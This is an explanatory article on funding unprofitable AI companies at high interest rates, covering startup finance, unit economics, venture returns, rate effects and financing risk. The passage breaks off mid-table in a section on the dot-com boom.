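# Funding unprofitable AI companies at high interest rates, compared with the dot-com and cryptocurrency booms

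## Two ways to build a company: growing at a loss and earning on each deal

Many companies that build or sell artificial intelligence (AI) spend more than they take in and rely on investors and lenders to cover the difference. Young technology companies have deliberately done this for decades to become large before becoming profitable, a practice usually called loss-making growth. It requires a continuing supply of outside money, and the price of that money moves with interest rates. The US policy rate, the short-term interest rate that the Federal Reserve sets, was near zero for most of the years from 2009 to 2021. In December 2026 it is well above that, though still below its level at the peak of the dot-com boom in 2000.

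Investors have backed loss-making companies on a large scale before, in the internet boom of the late 1990s and the cryptocurrency boom of 2017 to 2022. Both times, many of the companies failed when new money stopped arriving. Other businesses and funds avoid depending on new money by following a profit-per-deal model, in which they take on a sale or investment only if they expect it to earn back its cost.

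### How a startup raises and spends money

A startup usually raises money in funding rounds, in which several investors buy in on the same or similar terms within a set period. According to a glossary from the US securities regulator, the SEC (2024), the customary first step is a seed round, which pays for product development and market research. The money often comes from friends, family, wealthy individuals or early-stage funds. Series A then supports a company that has its first customers and some proof that the idea works. Series B pays for expansion, and Series C often prepares the company to list its shares. Much of the money is venture capital, which is invested in young private companies in exchange for shares, usually through funds that expect most investments to fail and a few to make up for the losses.

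In each funding round, the company and its investors agree on a valuation, the value of the whole business, which determines how much of the company the new money buys. In the SEC's example, an investor offers $250,000 at a valuation of $1 million. If that is the company's value before the investment (the pre-money valuation), the company is worth $1.25 million afterwards and the investor owns 20 percent. If it includes the investment (the post-money valuation), the investor owns 25 percent. Either way, the founders end up with a smaller share, which investors call dilution.

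Between rounds, the company spends its cash reserves. Cash burn is how much more cash it spends than it takes in over a period. Runway is the time until the cash runs out, or cash in hand divided by burn. A company with 18 million dollars in the bank and a burn of 1 million a month has 18 months of runway, or nine if burn doubles. Founders who run short before the next full round sometimes raise a smaller "bridge" round, but investors tend to take it as a sign that the company missed its targets, according to OpenVC's *Startup Glossary*.

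Venture investors get their money back at an exit, when the company lists its shares on a stock exchange or is sold to a buyer. Venture funds usually last ten years or longer because the money is locked in until an exit, according to the SEC's glossary. A listing makes shares easier to sell and improves a company's reputation, but it also brings strict reporting duties, according to an SEC staff report for fiscal year 2025. A sale can disappoint founders because venture investors usually hold preferred stock, which often carries a liquidation preference, the right to collect before ordinary shareholders do. An investor who put in 20 million dollars with this preference takes the first 20 million of the sale price. If the buyer pays 25 million, founders and staff share at most the remaining 5 million.

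A few companies grow without outside investment. OpenVC's glossary lists Mailchimp, an email-marketing service whose founders took none before selling it for 12 billion dollars.

### Two companies with the same sales

Two invented companies, Orchard and Sieve, illustrate how losses can differ between businesses. Both charge a customer 100 dollars a year and spend 120 dollars on advertising and sales staff to win that customer. Serving the customer then costs Orchard 60 dollars a year and Sieve 130 dollars.

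Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Orchard keeps 40 dollars of every 100, so its gross margin is 40 percent, while Sieve's is minus 30 percent. Payback time is the cost of winning a customer divided by the yearly gross profit from that customer, so Orchard's is 120 divided by 40, or three years. Sieve has no payback time, because each customer adds 30 dollars to its loss every year.

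Suppose both companies grow quickly for three years and then stop adding customers. The table assumes customers join at the start of the year, none leave, and neither company has other costs.

| Year | New customers | All customers | Revenue (dollars) | Orchard's result | Sieve's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | −80,000 | −150,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 300,000 | −120,000 | −330,000 |
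| 3 | 4,000 | 7,000 | 700,000 | −200,000 | −690,000 |
| 4 | 0 | 7,000 | 700,000 | +280,000 | −210,000 |
| 5 | 0 | 7,000 | 700,000 | +280,000 | −210,000 |

For three years, an outsider who knows only the companies' sales and that their losses are growing cannot tell them apart. Orchard's loss widens every year even though each customer is worth having, because it pays the 120 dollars at once and collects the 40 dollars slowly. By the end of year three, Orchard has used up 400,000 dollars of other people's money, which its existing customers repay during year five. Sieve has used up 1.17 million dollars by then and keeps losing money after it stops growing. If funding becomes scarce, a company in Orchard's position can respond by cutting its advertising, but Sieve will run out of cash even if it does the same.

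Orchard's case depends on customers staying. If a third of them leave each year, the average customer stays three years and Orchard only breaks even. A three-year payback is also slow for a software business. In *CAC Payback*, an article on a startup-advice site, Rutan (2026) calls 12 to 18 months healthy and anything over 24 months typically problematic.

Those standards come from a business with much higher margins. Traditional software had gross margins of 75 to 85 percent, since an extra user cost almost nothing to serve, and Nicolo (2026), in *Something Is Changing in the Unit Economics of Software*, argues that these margins justified burning cash to win customers. An AI product pays for computing on each user request, so its costs rise with use. *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?*, by the venture investor Tunguz (2026), uses a 40 percent gross margin for AI applications, the same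 as Orchard's. In another post, Tunguz put the median payback of a software startup at 15 months and pointed out that a shorter payback means less outside capital and faster growth. With an 80 percent margin and the same three years of growth, Orchard would lose 40,000 dollars in the first year, break even in the second and earn 80,000 in the third. It would need 40,000 dollars of outside money instead of 400,000.

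### The same contrast among investors

A venture fund can lose money on most of its investments and still do well. Suppose a fund puts 5 million dollars into each of 20 companies, 100 million in all. Twelve return nothing, six return what the fund put in (30 million in total), one returns ten times its investment (50 million), and one returns fifty times (250 million). The fund collects 330 million dollars, 3.3 times what it invested. If the best company had also returned nothing, the fund would have collected 80 million, and its investors would have lost money.

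Real venture returns also come largely from a few companies, though less so than in the invented fund, where two companies supply 300 of the 330 million dollars. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, examined US startups that received their first venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55 percent ended at a loss, while the 6 percent that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of all the money returned. The economists had to estimate many missing sale prices, but the result held under a wide range of assumptions. Levine (2019), in *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much*, cites a count of more than 21,000 financings from 2004 to 2013 in which almost two-thirds failed to return the capital.

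Its result is good but a little short of what venture funds aim for. Levine (2020), in *VC Fund Returns Are More Skewed Than You Think*, gives a rule of thumb of three times the money invested after fees, or about 3.5 times before fees. Fund managers often keep 20 percent of the profit, which Carta's *Startup Fundraising 101 glossary* calls carried interest. Here that would be 46 million dollars, leaving the fund's investors with 2.8 times their money before yearly management fees. They may also wait ten years for it, and higher interest rates reduce what a distant payment is worth today.

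Kerr and colleagues found that even a successful venture firm, which had invested more than 1 billion dollars, had little success predicting which of its companies would do best. Its partners scored each company when they first invested, and the correlation between those scores and the eventual returns was only 0.1.

Luck therefore plays a large part in any single fund's results. If each of the 20 companies has a one-in-twenty chance of becoming the fifty-times winner, the fund holds one winner on average, but it holds none about 36 percent of the time if the chances are independent. Chances are not independent for companies in the same industry. Liang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Picking Winners*, simulated funds whose companies tend to succeed or fail together. The average result did not change, but modest numbers of successes became rarer and extreme outcomes much more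 common. A fund of 20 AI startups that all buy computing from the same few suppliers is therefore less diversified than a fund of 20 unrelated companies.

Venture investors limit their losses by investing in stages, and Kerr and colleagues explain why with an example. A project costs 110 dollars and has a 1 percent chance of being worth 10,000. Its expected value is 100 dollars, so it is not worth funding. But suppose one project in ten passes a cheap test, and those that pass have a 10 percent chance of success. A project that passes is worth 1,000 dollars on average and costs 110, for an expected gain of 890. Since only one in ten passes, the test is worth running if it costs less than 89 dollars. Seed and Series A rounds pay for tests of this kind, and investors act on a bad result by refusing to fund the next round.

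Funding a company in stages works badly when each test is expensive. Venture firms briefly invested heavily in biofuel and solar companies, but largely withdrew after finding that the companies had to build large plants to learn whether the technology was profitable. AI model developers fall between search engine companies and solar companies. Their products reach customers as quickly as any website, but each attempt at a better model can require very large spending.

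Not everyone agrees that venture investors should focus mainly on finding rare winners. Andreessen Horowitz's *Performance Data and the Babe Ruth Effect in Venture Capital* makes the usual case for this approach, likening good venture investors to Babe Ruth, who was famous for both strikeouts and home runs. The venture firm is not neutral, since it makes its money this way. Scott Shane, a professor of entrepreneurship who also runs a small venture fund, disagrees. In CFA Institute's *Three Levers That Drive VC Returns* (2026), he states that about 90 percent of early-stage venture investors do worse, after fees, than a simple fund tracking the Nasdaq stock index, and argues that they would gain more from avoiding failures and paying lower prices than from chasing winners.

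Shane's model fund makes 100 investments of 1 million dollars each. Sixty return nothing, 25 return 1.8 times the money, ten return 5 times, four return 18 times and one returns 50 times. Shane puts the total at 2.6 times the money, but the listed outcomes add up to 217 million dollars, or about 2.2 times. Cutting failures by a tenth, or paying a tenth less, raises the return after tax by roughly 10 to 12 percent in Shane's calculation, while raising the chance of the fifty-times winner by a tenth adds only about 2 percent before tax.

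That ranking depends on how much of the fund's money comes from its best company. Shane's best company supplies less than a quarter of the proceeds, while the best company in the 20-company fund supplies three quarters. In the 20-company fund, cutting failures by a tenth would add about 6 million dollars if the rescued companies returned the money invested in them, and raising the chance of the big winner by a tenth would add 25 million. Shane's advice fits a fund that makes many small early bets better than one whose returns depend on one or two very large companies.

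### Investors who need every deal to pay

Lenders cannot work like a venture fund, because a loan never returns fifty times the amount lent. Suppose a lender divides the same 100 million dollars into 20 equal one-year loans at 10 percent interest. If every borrower repays, the lender collects 110 million. If one borrower repays nothing, the lender collects 104.5 million. A second such failure reduces the total to 99 million, a loss, whereas the venture fund could absorb twelve failures out of 20. Lenders therefore look for steady income or property they can seize, and charge more when either is in doubt.

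Royalty financiers resemble lenders. They give a company cash in return for a share of its future sales, usually until they have collected an agreed total. If one takes 5 percent of Orchard's sales, Orchard's yearly gross profit per customer drops from 40 dollars to 35 and its payback time rises to about three years and five months. The same deal raises Sieve's yearly loss per customer from 30 dollars to 35. Buyout funds buy controlling stakes in established companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and rely on the companies' own cash to pay off the debt, so a company with no spare cash is of little use to them.

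A company that earns on each deal needs outside money to start, and perhaps a loan to grow, which it can repay from its existing earnings. A company growing at a loss needs several rounds of funding from investors who accept that they may lose all of it, and the later rounds must arrive on time. This exposes it to financing risk, the danger that a sound company fails because later investors decline to fund its next stage.

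Growing at a loss makes sense for a company like Orchard, whose customers stay long enough to repay the cost of winning them, and more so if size brings an advantage that rivals cannot easily copy. Without that advantage, the company might as well grow slowly on its own profits. Investors also need a chance of a very large return, because the winners have to cover the failures. In the standard example, the venture firms Sequoia and Kleiner Perkins each invested $12.5 million in Google in 1999, when the search engine market was already crowded. By 2005 Sequoia's stake was worth over $4 billion, 320 times its cost, while a lender would have earned only interest. Earning on each deal is the better plan for a restaurant chain or a consultancy, where costs rise in step with sales and no outcome is enormous.

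### How a company can make one loss look like the other

Sieve's managers have several ways to make its loss look like Orchard's, some of them within the rules. The simplest is to move a cost to another line of the accounts. Suppose that of the 130 dollars Sieve spends per paying customer, 60 goes on serving that customer and 70 on serving free users. A Hacker News commenter, bfirsh, whose company charges customers to run AI models, wrote that businesses usually book free use as sales and marketing, so it does not lower gross margin. Sieve would then report a gross margin of 40 percent. Booking the 70 dollars this way is fair if the free users soon start to pay. But if Sieve must spend that money again every year to keep the same customer, it is a running cost, and Sieve still loses 30 dollars a year on each paying customer.

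Outsiders often cannot check whether a company earns money on each deal. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a figure for compute and infrastructure expense. But Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, cautions that this figure covers more than answering customers' requests, so it cannot be combined with revenue to calculate a gross margin.

Investors also compare customer lifetime value, the total a company expects to earn from a customer, with the cost of winning that customer. A common benchmark is a ratio of at least three to one. LaunchRock's *Unit Economics* says founders often mistakenly compute lifetime value from revenue instead of gross profit, which doubles or triples it. If customers stay four years, Orchard's true ratio is 160 dollars to 120, or 1.3. Computed from revenue, it is 400 to 120, or 3.3, which passes the benchmark. Sieve's ratio computed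 from revenue is also 3.3, although Sieve loses 120 dollars on each customer over those four years, before the cost of winning them.

A third method is to advertise sales growth and leave out costs. Startups like to quote annual recurring revenue, or ARR, which The Information, a technology news outlet, describes as typically the past month's subscription revenue multiplied by 12. The measure was first used for software subscriptions. Huxiu's *ARR真的是大模型企业的黄金指标吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, lists three conditions that make it meaningful: customers keep renewing, they find it costly to switch, and one more customer costs almost nothing to serve. Companies that charge per request for access to AI models struggle to meet any of them.

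ARR also depends heavily on the period used to calculate it. MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, told investors in August 2026 that its ARR had passed 800 million dollars. Managers later acknowledged that they had multiplied one week's revenue by 52. The company reported revenue of 116.6 million for the first half of the year, so the ARR figure implied monthly sales 3.4 times the half-year average. MiniMax's rival Zhipu published two ARR figures for the same date, about 1.6 billion dollars based on August's revenue and more than 2 billion based on the last week of August.

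Some startups go further and count contracts that have not yet begun to bring in money. In April 2026 Scott Stevenson, the founder of the AI company Spellbook, called this "a huge scam in AI startups". *How AI Startups Hallucinate Their Revenue Metrics*, by the newsletter writer lesbarclays, discusses the charge at length. *AI startups face scrutiny over revenue metrics used to promote rapid growth* (Chang, 2026) reported that by October other founders and investors were making the same complaint. One venture investor told Fortune (2025) that founders were under pressure to match companies that went from nothing to 100 million dollars of ARR in record time, which helps explain the temptation.

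Sieve's managers can make one honest argument, that the cost of serving a customer will fall. If computing becomes 30 percent cheaper each year, Sieve's annual cost per customer falls from 130 dollars to 91 in the second year, 64 in the third and 45 in the fourth. With the price still at 100, a customer who joined at the start repays the 120 dollars during the fifth year. Sieve would then make money on each customer as Orchard does, only more slowly. This works only if the price holds and the customer doesn't use more computing as it gets cheaper. According to Nicolo, that is hard for AI products because a company that saves money with a weaker model may lose its users to a rival with a better one. AI developers make a related claim that each model earns back its own training cost, but the company still loses money because the next model is larger.

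### Five facts for comparing booms

In any boom, investors back both companies that grow at a loss and companies that earn on each deal, and the difference becomes visible mostly when funding slows. How one boom compares with another depends partly on the policy rate, which sets what investors could earn safely elsewhere while they wait for an exit. It also depends on who supplied the money. A venture fund's investors have committed their money for a decade, a lender expects repayment on a set date, and a supplier that funds its own customers may stop when its sales fall.

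The source of revenue matters as much as its size. Sales to households and established businesses can outlast a boom, but sales to other startups disappear when those startups lose their funding. The more a company borrows, the less time it has, because it must keep paying interest, while a company financed with shares can cut its spending and wait. A high number of surviving companies suggests that many of the losses were like Orchard's, but financing risk makes this count less reliable, since some of the companies that failed would have repaid their investors if they could have raised one more round.

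## How interest rates reach startup investors

The US policy rate applies to overnight loans between banks, so it affects startups only indirectly. Higher rates reduce what investors will pay today for distant profits and make safe bonds more attractive to the pension funds and endowments that invest in venture funds. They can also raise the cost of loans, make it harder for companies to go public, and leave investors less sure that anyone will fund a company's next round.

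### What a distant profit is worth today

A profit of 100 dollars in ten years is worth less than 100 dollars now, because an investor could put a smaller sum elsewhere and let it grow. How much less depends on the required return, the yearly return the investor demands:

value today = future profit / (1 + required return)^years

At a required return of 10 percent, a profit of 100 dollars that arrives in ten years is worth 100 / 1.10^10, or 38.6 dollars, today. At 12 percent it is worth 32.2 dollars, which is 16.5 percent less. If the profit arrives in two years instead, the same change lowers its value by under 4 percent. Venture investors demand far more than 12 percent, partly to make up for their many failures. At 25 percent, one more percentage point still cuts the value of the ten-year profit by about 8 percent.

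| 100 dollars due in | At 10% | At 12% | Fall | At 25% | At 26% | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 82.6 | 79.7 | 3.5% | 64.0 | 63.0 | 1.6% |
| 5 years | 62.1 | 56.7 | 8.6% | 32.8 | 31.5 | 3.9% |
| 10 years | 38.6 | 32.2 | 16.5% | 10.7 | 9.9 | 7.7% |

A higher required return dilutes founders more. Suppose investors expect a startup to be worth 1 billion dollars in ten years and to need no further funding rounds. If they require a 25 percent annual return, they value it at 107 million dollars today, so a 20 million dollar investment buys 18.6 percent of the company. If they require 26 percent, they value it at 99 million dollars, and the same investment buys 20.2 percent.

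Planned losses make a company's value more sensitive to interest rates, because the losses come early and the profits late. Suppose the company with the 100-dollar profit due in ten years also expects to lose 5 dollars in two years. At a discount rate of 25 percent, that loss takes 3.2 dollars off the company's value today, leaving 7.5 dollars. At 26 percent the company is worth 6.8 dollars, a fall of about 10 percent, compared with about 8 percent if there were no loss.

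Changes in expected profit can outweigh changes in rates. If the profit investors expect in ten years rises from 100 dollars to 200, they can raise their required return from 25 percent to 34 percent and still pay the same price. A new technology that doubles expected profit therefore offsets a far larger rise in rates than central banks usually make.

### How much of a rate rise reaches the required return

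The return startup investors require is roughly the yield on a safe bond of the same length as the investment, plus an allowance for risk. When the policy rate rises, neither part rises by the full amount.

The yield on a ten-year government bond depends mostly on the overnight rates that investors expect over those ten years. If the Federal Reserve raises its rate by two points and investors expect it to reverse the increase after two years, the ten-year average rises by only 0.4 points. The profit due in ten years in the example then loses about 3 percent of its value at a required return of 25 percent. If investors expect the increase to last all ten years, it loses about 15 percent. The expected path of rates therefore affects the value of distant profits more than the latest decision does.

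The effect of a rate increase also depends on its cause. If the central bank is responding to inflation that investors expect to persist, they will also expect future dollar profits to rise with prices, which offsets some or all of the effect of the higher discount rate.

The allowance for risk moves separately from the safe rate. In *Monetary Policy and Innovation*, Ma and Zimmermann (2023) studied the effects of unexpected changes in the US policy rate. After a surprise increase of one percentage point, the part of corporate bonds' extra yield that default risk does not explain rose by up to 0.1 points for a year, and the Nasdaq stock index was 8 percent lower for three to four years. The rate increase itself lasted only about a year. One extra point for a single year lowers the value of a distant profit by about 1 percent, so a higher safe rate cannot explain most of the fall in share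 prices. Investors must also have expected lower profits, demanded more for taking risk, or both.

### Safe bonds as a rival to venture funds

The 20-company fund described earlier returned 2.8 times its investors' money over ten years, or about 11 percent a year. For a pension fund, that is nine percentage points a year more than a safe bond paying 2 percent, but only six more than one paying 5 percent.

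Suppose the pension fund needs to earn 7 percent a year to pay its pensions and can choose only between bonds and risky investments that return 11 percent on average. If bonds return 2 percent, it must put 56 percent of its money into the risky investments. If bonds return 5 percent, it needs to put in only 33 percent. Economists call taking more risk to make up for low rates a search for yield. Real pension funds have many more choices, but for the same reason, low rates push them towards venture capital and higher rates let them take less risk.

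Rising rates can also limit new commitments to venture capital because venture funds revalue their companies infrequently. Suppose a pension fund has 100 dollars, with 10 in venture capital, and limits venture capital to 10 percent of its portfolio. If rising rates reduce the value of its listed shares and bonds from 90 dollars to 72 while its venture holdings are still valued at 10, venture capital rises to about 12 percent of the portfolio. The pension fund then has to hold back from new commitments, even if its managers' opinion of venture capital has not changed.

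In *What Drives Venture Capital Fundraising?*, Gompers and Lerner (1998) used US data from 1972 to 1994 to test whether safe investments draw money away from venture funds. They compared the money promised to venture funds each year with the previous year's inflation-adjusted return on Treasury bills, economic growth, share prices, listings of venture-backed companies and tax rates. The Treasury bill return had no measurable effect on total commitments, and they concluded that economic growth was the only important macroeconomic factor. But their separate estimate for pension funds shows a clear negative effect. If they measured the bill return in percentage points, as its size implies, one extra point went with about 14 percent less money from pension funds. Money from individuals showed no such pattern. The pension estimate rests on only 17 yearly observations, so its exact size means little,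 but its negative direction fits the idea that institutions weigh venture funds against bonds.

Across 31 countries from 2004 to 2019, venture firms raised more money when central bank rates turned negative.

Higher interest rates reduce venture funding slowly, because investors in a venture fund cannot take back money they have already promised. A fund that raised its money just before a rate increase can keep investing for several years, and its managers run short of money when they try to raise the next fund.

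### The market for new listings

Going public is usually the most profitable exit for venture investors. A 1988 study by the consulting firm Venture Economics, cited by Gompers and Lerner, found that a dollar invested in a company that later went public earned an average profit of $1.95 over 4.2 years, or roughly 29 percent a year. A dollar invested in a company that was acquired earned 40 cents over 3.7 years, or roughly 10 percent a year.

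Rising rates can lower share prices and so prevent companies from listing. A delay reduces investors' yearly return even if the company eventually lists at the same price. If the listed companies in that study had taken two more years to reach the market, the yearly return would have fallen from 29 percent to 19 percent.

Listings swing much more than the economy does. In the United States, 27 venture-backed companies listed in 1982, 121 in 1983 and 53 in 1984. New commitments to venture funds more than doubled between 1982 and 1983. Economists disagree about whether listings drive funding or merely rise at the same time. Gompers and Lerner found that the value of the previous year's listings had no effect on total commitments once they accounted for economic growth and the other factors. But across 21 countries, listings were the strongest driver of venture investment, while economic growth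 had no significant effect.

The two findings may be compatible. Gompers and Lerner also examined individual venture firms and found that those whose companies had recently listed were more likely to raise a new fund, and that their new funds were larger. Listings may therefore determine which firms receive money even in a period when they do not change the total.

Investors also see a lively share market as a sign of opportunity. Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2005), in *Venture Capital Investment Cycles*, found that when public-market signals improved, the venture firms with the most experience in an industry increased their investments most, and the extra deals did not perform significantly worse. This counts against the view that money invested during a boom is mostly wasted, at least when experienced firms invest it.

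### The cost of borrowing

Few lenders will finance a young startup, so loan rates affect it less than they affect a shop or a factory. Borrowing matters more as a company grows, especially if it needs expensive equipment. Suppose a company has 100 million dollars in cash, burns 5 million a month and has a 500 million dollar loan whose interest follows the policy rate. Its cash will last 20 months. A two-point increase in the rate adds 10 million a year in interest and, if nothing else changes, shortens that to about 17 months.

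Loan rates have the greatest effect on buyout funds. *A Private Matter* (de Jager, 2025), an honours thesis at the University of Sydney, gives the example of the Australian department store Myer. A group of investors bought it in 2006 for about A$1.4 billion, of which they borrowed roughly A$950 million. Each extra percentage point of interest on a loan that size costs A$9.5 million a year. Higher rates therefore reduce what buyout funds can offer for any company, and a startup that hoped to sell to such a fund loses a possible exit.

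When US banks sharply reduced lending to small young companies in the late 1980s and early 1990s, venture commitments also fell, from 5.4 billion dollars in 1987 to 1.5 billion in 1991, measured in 1994 dollars. Gompers and Lerner used this period to test the idea that expensive loans could help venture funds, because founders who cannot afford a loan might sell shares instead.

### Financing risk

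Financing risk depends on what investors expect other investors to do, whereas the channels described so far affect a company's value or its cost of capital. A Series A investor who doubts that anyone will lead the Series B has a reason to turn down a good company.

*Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) models the risk of a funding drought and finds that it does the most harm to the most innovative companies. This is because investors can protect a company from a drought by giving it all the money at the start, but then they can't withhold money after a bad result.

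The staged project from the previous section illustrates the conflict. It costs 110 dollars to build and has a one-in-ten chance of passing a preliminary test, after which it is worth 1,000 dollars on average. We assume the test costs 60 dollars. A safer project has the same costs but passes the test nine times in ten and is then worth 200 dollars. The table shows the expected gain from each project under three arrangements.

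| | Innovative project | Safer project |
|---|---|---|
| Staged funding, next investor certain to appear | +29 | +21 |
| Staged funding, 40 percent chance that no next investor appears | −7 | −11 |
| All money provided and spent regardless of the test | −70 | +10 |

With reliable funding, the innovative project is the better investment. When the next round becomes doubtful, funding in stages is no longer worthwhile for either project. Investors can still fund the safer one by paying everything at the start, but they have to abandon the innovative one. *Financing Risk and Innovation* therefore proposes that extremely novel technologies may need "hot" financial markets to survive their early years. An earlier draft, *Financing Risk and Bubbles of Innovation* (2011), went further and argued that financial markets help cause waves of innovation instead of only responding to them.

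If investors' willingness to fund a startup depends on whether they expect it to raise another round, a rise in rates can do more damage than its effect on valuations would suggest. Investors should still fund a company at a lower price if higher rates only make it worth 8 percent less, but they can stop funding it altogether if the increase makes them all doubt the next round.

*Financing Risk and Entrepreneurial Activity* (Chen, 2025) estimates the risk that a startup will struggle to raise money later, in a study of 148,880 US venture-backed startups from 2000 to 2023. Chen had a large language model score Wall Street Journal articles for signs of this risk, used the scores to train two smaller models, and applied those models to 4.1 million news articles. The estimated risk peaked around the Nasdaq crash of 2000 and the 2008 financial crisis. For a typical startup, it fell sharply in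 the quarter of a funding round and returned to its old level within two quarters.

To separate cause from effect, Chen used changes in financing risk that followed swings in economic uncertainty, such as volatile oil prices and exchange rates. The main analysis includes only startups that had raised money in the previous six quarters. These startups were unlikely to be short of cash, so cutbacks would reflect doubts about raising more. A 10-point rise in the estimated probability of future funding trouble reduced their patents by 8 percent and their employment growth by about 20 percent. It also raised their quarterly chance of failure by 0.55 percentage points, almost three times the usual rate.

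Economic uncertainty can also hurt startups by making customers postpone purchases, and Chen's estimates may count some of that harm as financing risk. Chen found that the uncertainty shocks had no effect on earlier outcomes. This is evidence that the startups did not already differ before the shocks, but lost sales could still explain part of the estimates. The estimates also include financing risk from any cause, so they cannot show how much of it comes from interest rates.

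### Why high rates and high funding often occur together

Comparing interest rates with venture funding over time is the simplest way to measure the combined effect of these channels, but the results can mislead in either direction. Central banks often raise rates because the economy is strong, and a strong economy also brings startups more customers and better exits. Howell, Lerner and colleagues, in *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?*, found that innovation at venture-backed companies rises and falls with the economy even more than innovation in general. Funding may therefore rise at the same time as rates even if higher rates, on their own, reduce it.

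Gompers and Lerner found that individual venture firms were more likely to raise a fund after years of high Treasury bill returns, the opposite of what the bond channel predicts. They suggested that this was because venture capital grew rapidly in the early 1980s, when inflation-adjusted rates happened to be high. In 1979 the US Department of Labor had clarified that pension funds could invest a small part of their money in venture capital without breaching their duty of prudence. Yearly commitments to venture funds rose from $427 million in 1978 to $5.5 billion in 1983, in 1994 dollars, and pension funds' share doubled.

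Long-term trends can make interest rates appear to affect venture investment more than they do. *Essays on Finance, Macrofinance, and Machine Learning applied in Finance* (Marinho, 2025), a doctoral thesis, reports a correlation of −0.74 between the number of venture deals and the ten-year US Treasury rate. But long-term rates fell for most of the period from 1990 to 2021, while the venture industry grew for many reasons, including the spread of the internet. Two series that move steadily in opposite directions have a strong negative correlation even if neither affects the other.

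### Studies of unexpected rate changes

Recent research avoids both problems by studying only the unexpected part of each rate change, which economists call a monetary policy shock. When the Federal Reserve raises its rate by 0.25 percentage points, the shock is zero if traders expected the increase and 0.25 points if they expected no change. Marinho measures shocks by how much interest rate futures move in the half hour around each announcement. Ma and Zimmermann mainly use an older series that covers 1969 to 2007 and excludes the part of each change that economic conditions explain.

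Both studies find a substantial effect. Ma and Zimmermann estimate that a surprise increase of one percentage point reduced US venture investment by as much as 25 percent over the following one to three years, and research spending by listed companies by about 3 percent. They acknowledge that the 25 percent figure is imprecise because venture investment varies so much from quarter to quarter. Marinho used 30,805 companies that received venture money between 1990 and 2023 and found that a surprise increase of 0.25 percentage points reduced the number of deals by 2.3 percent and the money invested by 5.4 percent. Multiplying the fall in money invested by four gives about 22 percent for a full point, close to Ma and Zimmermann's estimate, although the two studies used different data and different measures of surprise.

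Investors' appetite for risk is only part of the explanation. Ma and Zimmermann found that patenting also fell at large listed companies, which usually have enough cash to fund their own research, and that it fell more in industries that depend heavily on the state of the economy. These companies probably cut back because they expected fewer sales. A tax increase worth 1 percent of national income, which works mainly by reducing spending, also reduced venture investment by about 25 percent. When rates rise, weaker demand from customers may therefore matter as much as investors' caution.

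The studies disagree about which startups are most affected. Ma and Zimmermann found that investment fell in both early and late rounds. In Marinho's data, the whole fall came from seed rounds, while Series B companies received more money. Marinho attributes this to the discounting arithmetic above and to funds' limited investment periods. Startup prices adjust slowly after a rate increase, so new seed deals are temporarily too expensive. A fund with enough time left can wait for prices to drop, but one near the end of its investment period cannot, so it moves its money to older companies that are closer to an exit. About 64 percent of the venture firms in Marinho's data invest at more than one stage. Chen, by contrast, found that older and larger startups reacted more strongly to financing risk.

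Marinho also found that a surprise rate increase of 0.25 percentage points raised the chance that an early-stage company failed within a year by more than 4 percentage points, or 31 percent, while surprise cuts had little effect. Marinho counts a company as failed if it disappears from the database of deals for at least a year after its last round. But the thesis also shows that rate increases lengthen the time between rounds for early-stage companies, so some of the apparent failures may be companies that were still operating and took longer to raise money.

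Venture firms also took about 93 days longer to raise a new fund after the same 0.25-point surprise, on top of the usual 15 months. De Jager's Australian data from 2005 to 2024, which cover buyout funds as well as venture capital, show much larger effects in the same direction. A 0.25-point surprise reduced the number of funds raised by about 10 percent, investments by 12 percent and exits by 9 percent, with the largest effects in buyouts. The amount of money raised fell by 40 percent. That drop probably reflects the small size of the market, in which a few big funds can dominate the total, more than the effect of interest rates in general.

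None of these estimates can safely be applied to a large, well-announced series of rate increases. The Federal Reserve raised its rate by more than five points in 2022 and 2023. If each of five one-point increases had reduced venture investment by 25 percent, the total would have fallen by about three quarters. Ma and Zimmermann put the actual decline at about 30 percent a year, with declines in every major industry. Generative AI was an exception in 2023, largely because Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI.

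Some startups that still get funded can benefit when there is less money available. In the model in *A General Equilibrium Study of Venture Capitalists' Effort on Entrepreneurship* (2024), lower interest rates bring in weaker startups as well as more venture capitalists, and the startups that would have been funded anyway get less attention from their investors. Higher rates would reverse this, although the result depends on the numbers assumed in the model.

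Some technologies have also grown while borrowing was expensive. Ma and Zimmermann point out that electrification spread from the 1890s to the 1920s despite the financial panics of 1893 and 1907, and that computing advanced through the high inflation and interest rates of the 1970s and 1980s. They think a wave of innovation several times larger than normal can survive poor economic conditions, though it would perhaps be smaller than in good ones.

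## 1995 to 2002: the dot-com boom and bust

The dot-com boom was a surge of investment in companies that sold goods, advertising or services over the internet, and in the companies that built its networks. Its usual starting point is August 9, 1995, when Netscape, which made an early web browser, listed its shares. The Nasdaq Composite, a share index heavy with technology companies, rose from 1,114 in August 1996 to a peak close of 5,048.62 on March 10, 2000, then fell 78 percent, back to 1,114, by October 2002 (Pastor and Veronesi, 2004, *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*).

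### Interest rates and funding, year by year

The boom began just after the Federal Reserve doubled its policy rate, from 3 percent at the start of 1994 to 6 percent in February 1995. The Federal Reserve's *Open Market Operations* lists every change that followed. The rate was 5.25 or 5.5 percent from January 1996 until September 1998. The Federal Reserve cut it three times that autumn, to 4.75 percent, after Russia defaulted on its debts and a large hedge fund nearly collapsed. It then raised the rate six times between June 1999 and May 2000, to 6.5 percent, and cut it eleven times in 2001, to 1.75 percent.

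The table compares these rates with the supply of money. Figures for venture investment up to 2000 come from SSTI's *Total Venture Capital Investments By State, 1991-2000*, and those for the last two years come from the National Venture Capital Association's *Venture Capital Investing Flat in Q4* (2003). The two sources differ slightly, with the association reporting $21.6 billion for 1998 and SSTI $22.8 billion. Figures for new money promised to venture funds come from Science and Engineering Indicators' *New capital committed to U.S. venture capital funds* (2006), and the number of US listings comes from Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2026).

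| Year | Policy rate at year end | Venture investment ($ billion) | New money for venture funds ($ billion) | Listings | Technology listings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 5.5% | 5.8 | 10.0 | 462 | 205 |
| 1996 | 5.25% | 11.7 | 12.2 | 677 | 276 |
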